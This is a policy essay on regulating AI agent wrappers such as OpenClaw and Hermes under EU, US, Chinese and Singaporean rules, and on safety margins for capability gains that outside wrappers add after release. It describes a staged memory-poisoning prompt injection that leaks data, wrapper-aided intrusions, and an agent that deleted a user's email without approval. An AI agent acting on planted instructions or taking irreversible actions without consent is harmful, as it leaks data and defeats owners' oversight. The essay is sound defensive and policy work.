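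The Act's treatment of a wrapper that comes without a model, such as OpenClaw, is less clear. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs what output to produce, and a wrapper can't do that until someone connects it to a model. A lawyer could argue that the hobbyist has published a component and that each user assembles the system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has not resolved this point.

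The hobbyist may also fall outside the Act because posting code as a pastime is arguably not a commercial activity. Most duties for systems belong to the "provider", who puts the system on the EU market or into service there. Supplying a system counts as putting it on the market only if done in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the system is free. A company that gives away a wrapper to attract customers, as Nous Research might be doing with Hermes, has a weaker argument that its activity is not commercial.

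In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* changed several of the Act's dates, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model developers | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | None |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | None |
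| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Older systems got until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New rule |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 December 2027 | Delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Delayed from August 2027 |

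### The open-source exemption

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption surprisingly limited because it does not cover prohibited systems, high-risk systems or systems subject to the transparency rules in Article 50.

The transparency rules are the most likely to affect a general assistant. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission says an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will contact people, it should build the agent to disclose this whenever contact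 is reasonably likely. Coding assistants normally count as obvious, so the builder of a wrapper for programmers has little to do. But OpenClaw can email strangers, who may not know that a program wrote to them.

An open-source provider of such an assistant therefore can't rely on the exemption for this rule. Complying would be easy, since the wrapper could add a line to each message, but any user could remove it. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) records that the Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July, but that they apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. The duty in the Act has nevertheless applied since 2 August.

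The new ban on tools for making sexual images also applies to open-source systems. It covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. It also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without major technical changes, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Many of the undressing apps that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face would probably qualify if their makers count as supplying the EU market. The EU has no matching ban on wrappers built for hacking, and the AI Act does not list penetration testing as a high-risk use. The Act therefore places fewer duties on the maker of Cochise, the penetration-testing wrapper, than on the maker of a conversational personal assistant.

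### The one-third threshold for modified models

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose technology apply to whoever provides the model. Its text does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said that this should happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model:

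*M* / *C* > 1/3

*M* is the compute used for the modification's training, and *C* is the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate *C*, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so it rarely comes near the threshold. Running a model inside a wrapper can use a lot of computing power, but none of it trains the model, so *M* and the ratio are both zero, however large the model is and however much the wrapper improves it. For example, the agent wrapper LATS would count as zero under the guidelines, despite its compute-equivalent gain of more than 10 on a coding benchmark.

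The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, since fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* also said that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not be unduly burdened for small changes. Both reasons make sense for fine-tuning. But the guidelines also make heavy modifiers responsible on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. That reasoning fits some wrappers too, since OpenAI evidently did not foresee how far Schema would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

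The guidelines apply the wider wording about a significant change in capabilities to changes to the model. A wrapper leaves the model as it was, so the wording doesn't appear to cover even a powerful one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower: modifiers become providers only when they pass the one-third line. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission says its approach may change as technology develops, so it could add a test based on capability without new legislation.

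If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider, even if the company has done no training itself. A start-up that puts a wrapper around an open-weight model should therefore read the licence, because the company could take on documentation and copyright duties for a model it knows little about.

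### What the model's developer and the deploying company must do

The AI Act addresses gains from wrappers mainly by requiring the developers of the most capable models to anticipate them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Throughout the model's life, its developer must evaluate and secure it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if the model has an open licence. Developers who follow the voluntary code of practice are also expected to consider the model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, partly based on how well it uses tools.

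Developers of less capable open-weight models have lighter duties. If the licence is open and the model is free, they need not supply technical documentation to authorities or to people who build on the model. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires payment above a certain number of users, does not count as open. Wrapper authors who build on these free models therefore have no right to the information they would need to judge the risks.

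Apart from the model's developer, the recruitment company will have the most to do. Sorting job applications is a high-risk use, and a company that adapts a general system for it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it will need risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation. A high-risk provider must normally sign a written agreement with its suppliers for the help it needs, but the 2026 regulation keeps an exemption from this duty for people who publish tools and components under an open licence. If the hobbyist's wrapper counts as a system in its own right, its provider may owe some cooperation, but can avoid this by clearly stating, perhaps with just a sentence in the README, that nobody is to turn it into a high-risk system.

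The company is therefore responsible for software whose author has no obligations to it and for a model it can't inspect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises companies to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That inventory could be very long for a wrapper with a shell and a web browser, but restricting the agent's tools first would shorten it.

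A company that deploys its agent before December 2027 may avoid these duties for longer, because the Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. The amendments don't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. It should, since a new model can change what an agent does far more than rewriting the wrapper can. However, the user may be the one who replaces the model, by editing one line of a settings file.

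The amendments also divide supervision according to who made the wrapper. The AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, generally supervises a system when the same company or corporate group made both the wrapper and the model. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would supervise Codex running a GPT model, while a national authority would supervise OpenClaw running the same model. So the office that knows most about leading models will have no direct power over most community wrappers, even when they use those models.

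### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, is better suited to a wrapper's ordinary security flaws. It applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings, fix flaws and check the open-source components they use. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The July amendments clarify how this law fits with the AI Act's security rules for high-risk systems but don't change the Cyber Resilience Act itself.

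A hobbyist who doesn't make money from a wrapper has no duties under this law. The law has a special category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain exploited flaws and serious incidents, but authorities can't fine them for failing to do so. The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward, because Tencent and other companies build services on its code. Steinberger would not have been one when he ran the project alone, because only organisations can be stewards.

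As a steward, the foundation does not have to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox by default. A company that sells a product based on OpenClaw will have to choose secure defaults, and may pass its improvements back to the project. These changes could make accidents and break-ins through OpenClaw less common. They would not hinder someone who uses the software to attack others, because a wrapper without flaws can still follow a criminal's instructions.

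### State laws and federal standards in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in their own later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The hobbyist and the recruitment company have no duties under SB 53 because neither trains a model anywhere near that scale.

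New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments made it similar to the Californian law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Like the Californian law, it does not regulate wrapper authors.

These laws also set a high threshold for harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The intrusions in Thailand and Taiwan were serious, but nothing published about them suggests losses near $1 billion. Even if the attackers had used a Californian company's model, the company might not have had to report the attack. A state that wanted early warning of what wrappers can do would need a lower reporting threshold.

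Federal work specific to agents consists mainly of voluntary standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents. In February, NIST began an initiative on agent standards that includes security, identity and ways for agents to work together. If popular wrappers adopted a common way for agents to identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do, a website or employer could refuse agents that lacked permission. Attackers would have no reason to identify their agents honestly, so the standards would mostly help with accidents and assigning responsibility.

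### Restricting open-weight models

A restriction on open-weight models would affect wrappers more than any of these American rules, because it would force more agents to run on hosted models, whose providers can look for abuse. US policy has mostly avoided such restrictions. In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict them. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of advanced models but exempted those already published, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open models.

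The incidents of 2026 gave both sides of this debate more evidence. People who favour restrictions can cite the attacker who connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model. They can also argue that nobody can withdraw weights when a later wrapper makes them more dangerous. Opponents can cite Hugging Face, which needed an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion after hosted models refused to help. An American ban on publishing weights would also leave Chinese models online and probably make users more dependent on them.

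A required delay before release would be less restrictive than a ban. A developer that had to offer a new model only as a hosted service for six months could learn what outsiders build around the model before publishing its weights. This would help only if foreign developers did the same or were at least six months behind, so the delay would probably have to be short.

### China's limits and Singapore's advice

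China's March 2026 restrictions on OpenClaw apply to office computers in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. The authorities were worried about leaks, deleted data and heavy energy use. Some local governments in technology and manufacturing centres announced subsidies and other support for OpenClaw businesses.

These policies are compatible because the restrictions apply to workplaces that hold sensitive data and answer to the state, while companies elsewhere can keep experimenting. The government can enforce the restrictions through managers and IT departments, without policing everyone who writes or downloads code. Other governments could easily copy this approach, since any employer can decide what runs on its computers. But it protects only the organisations that follow it, and it doesn't stop outsiders from using OpenClaw to attack them.

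Singapore chose to give advice through a case study, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May 2026. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* applies the country's voluntary framework for agents to this one wrapper, drawing on the experience of government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. By late April, a public database listed more than 400 flaws in OpenClaw, over 100 of them high-severity and more than 10 critical. The developers had fixed many, but people kept finding new ones.

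Some of the risks come from the wrapper's design. OpenClaw has the same access to files as the person who installs it, unless that person turns on the sandbox. If its owner adds it to a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from anyone there. Its long-term memory also allows an attack in stages. An attacker might plant one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when the agent writes a financial report, and another to copy any combined dataset to an outside backup. Each instruction looks reasonable alone, but together they leak the data, possibly weeks later.

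IMDA advises users to keep OpenClaw off critical systems and their main computers, and to run several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. The wrapper or the surrounding system should enforce human approval instead of leaving it to the prompt, a measure that might have saved Summer Yue's email. The most important controls, such as the off switch and the logs, should sit where the agent can't change them. IMDA also recommends testing these controls by trying to break them. For example, a user can ask the agent to clean up a folder and check that it stops for approval before deleting anything.

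IMDA's guidance is more useful to someone running an agent than anything in the AI Act, and IMDA produced it within six months of OpenClaw's release. But it has no legal force, and IMDA addressed it to users and the organisations that deploy the software. IMDA asks them to make up for permissive defaults that the maintainers could change for everyone who installs the next version.

### Regulating downstream developers

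Williams and colleagues compare three ways governments can address the risk from modified models. They can regulate downstream developers directly, require upstream developers to reduce the risk from modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing civil law. Governments can also combine these approaches. Many of the paper's detailed examples concern fine-tuning rather than wrappers.

Regulating downstream developers directly would let an authority act against a dangerous modification. These developers might have to register, document their changes, test the result or report incidents. Even from light duties such as registration, regulators would learn who is modifying models and how. The main objection is that compliance costs fall hardest on small developers, so some would leave the market and large companies would become more dominant. Enforcement would also be difficult because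 regulators would have many more developers to monitor, and some would break the rules in the hope of not being caught. Others would try to comply but lack the model access needed for proper testing.

These objections are stronger for wrappers than for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes data and hardware, but anyone with a coding agent can build a wrapper in an afternoon. A registration rule would also have to specify which of OpenClaw's many forks count as new modifications. Many wrapper authors are unpaid, and some are anonymous or live abroad.

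Williams and colleagues sketch a narrow rule that would apply only to people who modify a model the law already regulates. They would be covered if they had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards in a significant way, or had other reasons to believe the modification could create unacceptable risk. Signs of such risk could include a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of substantial compute. Anyone covered would have to register, and then show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had brought it under control.

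The compute sign would miss every wrapper, as the EU's one-third threshold does, but the capability sign would work much better. It would probably cover cochise but not Schema, which only made models better at puzzle games. However, the rule treats a modification as belonging to a particular model, while cochise lets users choose the model. Its developers could comply on the day they published it and still have to do a new safety assessment whenever a better model came out. It would be fairer to put that duty on whoever offers a wrapper and model together, such as a company that sells access to an attack agent running on a named model.

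### Making upstream developers responsible

Requiring upstream developers to deal with modifications keeps the number of regulated companies small, and many of them already do some of this work. Williams and colleagues list measures such as checking customers, monitoring use, limiting modifications and allowing for likely modifications when judging whether a model is safe. They acknowledge that many of these are impractical for open models. The table shows how the measures carry over from fine-tuning on a developer's own service to wrappers.

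| Measure | Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Wrapper on a hosted model | Wrapper on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the size of the modification | Yes, by limiting compute or data | No, though the host can limit requests | No |
| Check who the customer is | Yes | Yes, but the wrapper's author may not be a customer | No |
| Monitor and cut off access | Yes, including the training data | Partly, through the agent's requests | No |
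| Forbid dangerous modifications | Yes, in the contract | Yes, in the terms of use | Only in the licence, which is hard to enforce |
| Test likely modifications before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Testing before release is the only measure that works in every case, so an upstream rule designed for wrappers would depend heavily on it. The developer would have to test the model in strong wrappers and leave a safety margin for better ones. The gain from Schema suggests that this margin would sometimes need to be very large.

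Upstream duties could also harm competition. A developer that is legally responsible for what outsiders build has a reason to prohibit outside wrappers, or to store and inspect much more of its customers' data. This is a practical concern because the leading labs sell their own wrappers. Anthropic has already shown how quickly a provider can make a rival wrapper more expensive to use, and a legal duty would give companies a publicly acceptable reason to do so. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring providers to apply the same safety conditions to their own wrappers as to everyone else's.

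### Guidance, existing law and the recommended mix

Voluntary guidance needs no new legislation and lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory. It might also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. Williams and colleagues suggest, for example, that downstream developers modify only models that come with technical documentation and a way to report incidents, and assess any change they suspect has increased risk. A developer whose wrapper works with any model can't follow the first part, since the user picks the model. Guidance for wrappers would be more useful if it focused on what the developer controls, such as default permissions, the sandbox and approval steps. IMDA's advice covers these and could easily be rewritten for maintainers.

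Existing civil law can deal with harms that nobody thought to write a rule about. But it develops slowly, and a victim may be unable to prove that a particular developer's carelessness caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance for both upstream and downstream developers now, and include modification risk in any regulation of upstream developers. They also recommend monitoring harm from modified models, and adding targeted duties for downstream developers only if serious risks remain. This order makes sense for wrappers too, since guidance costs little and upstream developers have the resources to run tests. The EU already follows much of it by placing duties on developers of the most capable models and setting a high threshold for when modifiers take on duties.

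The evidence for the last step has grown since Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025. The intrusions in Thailand and Taiwan both involved open wrappers. Yet a duty on downstream developers would probably not have prevented either one, because the attackers would not have registered their systems and the wrappers' maintainers had built general assistants. Such a duty could do more to prevent accidents, by requiring the organisations behind widely used wrappers to turn the sandbox on by default and require approval for irreversible actions. A regulator could enforce this against foundations and companies, which it can locate and which have reputations to protect, and leave individual hobbyists alone.

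## Testing models for gains that outsiders add later

Rules that make upstream developers responsible for later modifications depend heavily on tests before release, but developers can run those tests only in wrappers that already exist. If someone publishes a better wrapper a year later, the model can do more than it did in testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse.

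A release test can also miss abilities that existing wrappers would have revealed. OpenAI already had the settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so more careful testing would have caught that gain. Schema raised the score much further, but nobody could have tested the model in Schema before somebody wrote it.

A safety margin is an allowance for gains that outsiders add later. The developer adds it to the model's test score and treats the model as dangerous if the total reaches the danger line.

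### METR's measurements in 2024

In March 2024, METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. Under the protocol, developers adjust a model's score for improvements that might be made after the test. In a companion study, METR tried to measure how large such improvements are.

The study tested agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service and answering research questions. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. The basic wrapper could only run commands and Python code, and later versions added a web browser, file editing and other tools. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

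| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's further training, in the basic wrapper | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 as of June 2023, in the basic wrapper | 30% (± 6) |
| The same model in METR's best wrapper | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's further training added 26 points, about as much as METR gained by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its best wrapper. METR's own improvements added 8 points, but this was not statistically significant, and the true gain could have been zero or about twice as large. Two open-source agents, including a version of AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than the basic wrapper, so a developer that tests only in a popular community wrapper may underestimate what its model can do.

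METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for agent work, but still expected substantial room for improvement. It recommended a safety margin but did not specify its size.

The measured gains may have been too high, because METR picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between its agents and spent only a day or two getting the untrained GPT-4 to work as an agent. They may also have been too low, because METR had limited access for fine-tuning and left out several obvious techniques. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to improve. An 8-point margin would also have been far too small for Schema, which beat OpenAI's own settings by 57 points.

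METR's protocol includes a scale that could express a margin in more general terms than points on one test. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level's tasks taking about four times as long as those in the level below. Adding up an agent's success rates across the levels gives *L*, and the agent's time horizon in hours is

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

For example, an agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five lowest levels, and on none at higher levels, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. A wrapper that adds 0.5 to *L* doubles the horizon, whatever it was before, because 4^0.5 = 2. A developer could therefore set its margin at, say, one doubling. METR acknowledged that it had not yet confirmed that scores rise smoothly as models improve.

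### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 28%. In the past, new wrappers have added about 15 points to a model's score within a year of its release.

The model scores 28%, which is 12 points below the danger threshold, so it passes if the developer adds no margin. A 15-point margin raises its adjusted score to 43%, so the developer should treat it as dangerous now. If the gains arrive steadily, the model's real score will reach the threshold after 12/15 of a year, or a little under ten months.

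The size of the margin depends on how long it has to last. A developer that hosts the model and retests it every six months only has to allow for the gain before the next test, which is 7.5 points. The model passes at release with an adjusted score of 35.5%. Six months later it scores 35.5% before adjustment and 43% after, so the developer restricts it before it becomes dangerous. By then, customers have had six months of freer use.

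A developer that publishes the weights can't restrict the model later, so its margin has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model.

| Release | Margin | Adjusted score at release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a retest after six months | 7.5 points | 35.5% | Passes for now |
| Open weights, in use for one year | 15 points | 43% | Fails |
| Open weights, in use for two years | 30 points | 58% | Fails |

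Gains come in jumps, and one good wrapper could use up a six-month margin in a day, so a host has to watch for new wrappers between scheduled tests. It should also allow for theft, because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. According to METR's protocol, a developer thinking of publishing weights must consider the fine-tuning others might do as well as new wrappers. Retesting an open-weight model can still warn defenders and inform the developer's next release.

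### What current frameworks require

The most detailed provisions are in the EU's code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so developers choose their own and explain it in a report to the EU's AI Office.

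Signatories must also test with wrappers and tools at least as good as those that likely attackers could use. The tests should match the model's expected use, including use with wrappers that the developer knows people use with similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. After the intrusions in Thailand and Taiwan, a signatory would find it hard to justify leaving Hermes and OpenClaw out of its tests.

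The code calls for light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. A developer can define these points by time, computing power or access to new tools, for example. It must update its report when something seriously undermines its case that the model is safe, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and the tools available to it have not changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The code lists access to additional tools and new uses in AI systems among the reasons for an update, so a developer would need a strained reading to argue that an outsider's wrapper changes nothing about its model.

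The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New wrappers may make some of them more capable before then.

The companies' frameworks are vaguer. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number, and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It says it "may" run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed. A powerful community wrapper could be such a reason, but OpenAI's examples of when to update a report involve only its own systems.

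Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly released models. The company also publishes analyses when it has a significantly more capable model. The rules for these reports don't mention wrappers or set a margin, though a regular report could take a new wrapper into account. An earlier version of the policy let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold, but it didn't quantify that margin.

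Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described a mechanism much like the hosted model in the example. The company would set an alert threshold to flag when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test, and would aim to test the model in suitable wrappers. If progress was using up the "safety buffer", the company could test more often or change the threshold. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls it an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgment.

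Some companies don't make even general promises. In an earlier count of at least 12 company policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven covered how to bring out a model's abilities in tests and nine covered how often to test.

Outsiders can judge a margin only if they know how thorough the tests were. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about how thoroughly they tested. It records, for example, whether a developer varied the computing power in hacking tests, or counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Such choices can change a score by more than a modest margin would.

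### Testing in several wrappers and testing again

Better tests at release leave less for the margin to cover. Gundlach and colleagues suggest estimating the most a model can do by running it in several wrappers and taking the best result. Part of that result will be luck. If five wrappers each have a true success rate of 28% on a test of 100 tasks, and their luck is independent, the best of the five will typically score about 33%.

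METR's protocol avoids most of this problem by dividing the tasks. Testers improve the prompts and wrappers on one set, then score the agent on tasks they kept aside. They are also supposed to spend at least twice as much on computing as it would cost to pay a person for the task, and to read the records of failed runs. Someone reading the ARC-AGI-3 runs might have noticed that the wrapper was discarding the model's reasoning.

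After release, a developer could run a short set of automated tests every few months in the most popular community wrappers, and repeat the full tests only if a score jumped. Full tests are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new wrapper. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and the EU code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. A developer could decide when to test again by watching software repositories, online forums and public leaderboards, which the code suggests monitoring.

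Outside evaluators can do some of this testing. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, so a government institute could do it without the developer's help. For hosted models, signatories to the code commit to giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable model versions and to those with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days.

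### Agents that improve other agents

A margin based on past gains assumes that people will keep improving wrappers at roughly the same pace. Auto-Enhance, a benchmark proposed in 2024, would test whether AI agents can improve wrappers themselves. One agent receives another agent's code and tries to raise the second agent's score on an existing benchmark, for example in programming or hacking. The first agent's score is the size of that improvement.

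In an early trial, an agent running on GPT-4o rewrote the prompt for a small model that sorted research abstracts by topic. Its two prompts achieved 40% and 44% accuracy, compared with 0% and 24% for two human-written prompts. This was weak evidence, because the human prompts were naive and the agent had been told which function to edit and which script to run. The proposal also included a warning that such a benchmark could produce better wrappers as a by-product, and a commitment to take care in publishing them.

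GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools while playing ARC-AGI-3. If a new model can substantially improve its own wrapper, gains that used to take outsiders a year could arrive within days of release. A developer can measure some of these gains before release by giving the model time to improve its wrapper on practice tasks and then scoring it on new ones.

### Bounties and incident reports

A developer or government could also pay outsiders to raise a model's score. Entrants would submit their wrappers, and the organiser would run them on private tasks so that nobody could tailor a wrapper to the test. Anthropic already uses bounties to find ways around its safeguards, and one of its goals is for its own testers to outperform all the bounty participants combined. That suggests outsiders still find weaknesses that the company's staff miss.

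A bounty for higher scores on hacking tests would pay people to make models better at hacking, and losing entrants might publish their work. The organiser could reduce this risk by requiring confidentiality or by using harmless tasks that need similar skills. The prize might also have to be large, because a very good wrapper could be worth more if sold as a product.

Incident reports show what people have done with a model, but only after the harm has occurred. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. It must also look for incidents in sources such as news stories, police reports and research papers. These duties could cover intrusions like those in Thailand and Taiwan.

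Reports under the code should cover the chain of events and the model's part in it, but there is no specific requirement to identify the wrapper the attacker used. If reports included the wrapper's name and version, the AI Office could notice when attackers used the same wrapper with several companies' models. Many attacks with open-weight models will still go unreported, since the models' developers may never learn of them.

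### Objections to safety margins

The main objection to adding a margin for later wrappers is that there is too little data to support any particular number. METR's result was inconclusive, the published compute-equivalent gains come from old techniques, and nobody has measured how fast wrappers improve. But a developer that uses no margin is in effect assuming that later wrappers will add nothing, and most other estimates would be better.

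Gains vary by model and task, so a single margin would be too large in some areas and too small in others. A developer could set a separate margin for each kind of risk. The margin for hacking should probably be larger than the margin for tasks where success is harder to check.

A large margin could also block useful releases. In the invented example, a 15-point margin flags every model that scores between 25% and 40%, including some that would never have become dangerous. This is a moderate problem for a hosted model, because the developer can still release it with stronger safeguards. But people can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, so the margin may determine whether the public gets the weights at all. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, needed a model they could run themselves.

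METR says that when a model first reaches a worrying score, its developer should often pause and test more carefully before taking expensive precautions, which would spare some harmless models from those precautions. METR also warns that a company under commercial pressure might design the new tests to get the result it wants, and calls for outside experts to examine them.

Competition makes a safety margin less effective if only one company uses it. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Common standards would help, but they would have to cover Chinese developers too.

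Developers could improve the data fairly cheaply by retesting old models with each strong new wrapper and publishing the scores. After a few years they could base their margins on measured gains for each kind of task. Open-weight models are especially suitable for this because their weights don't change and anyone can repeat the tests.
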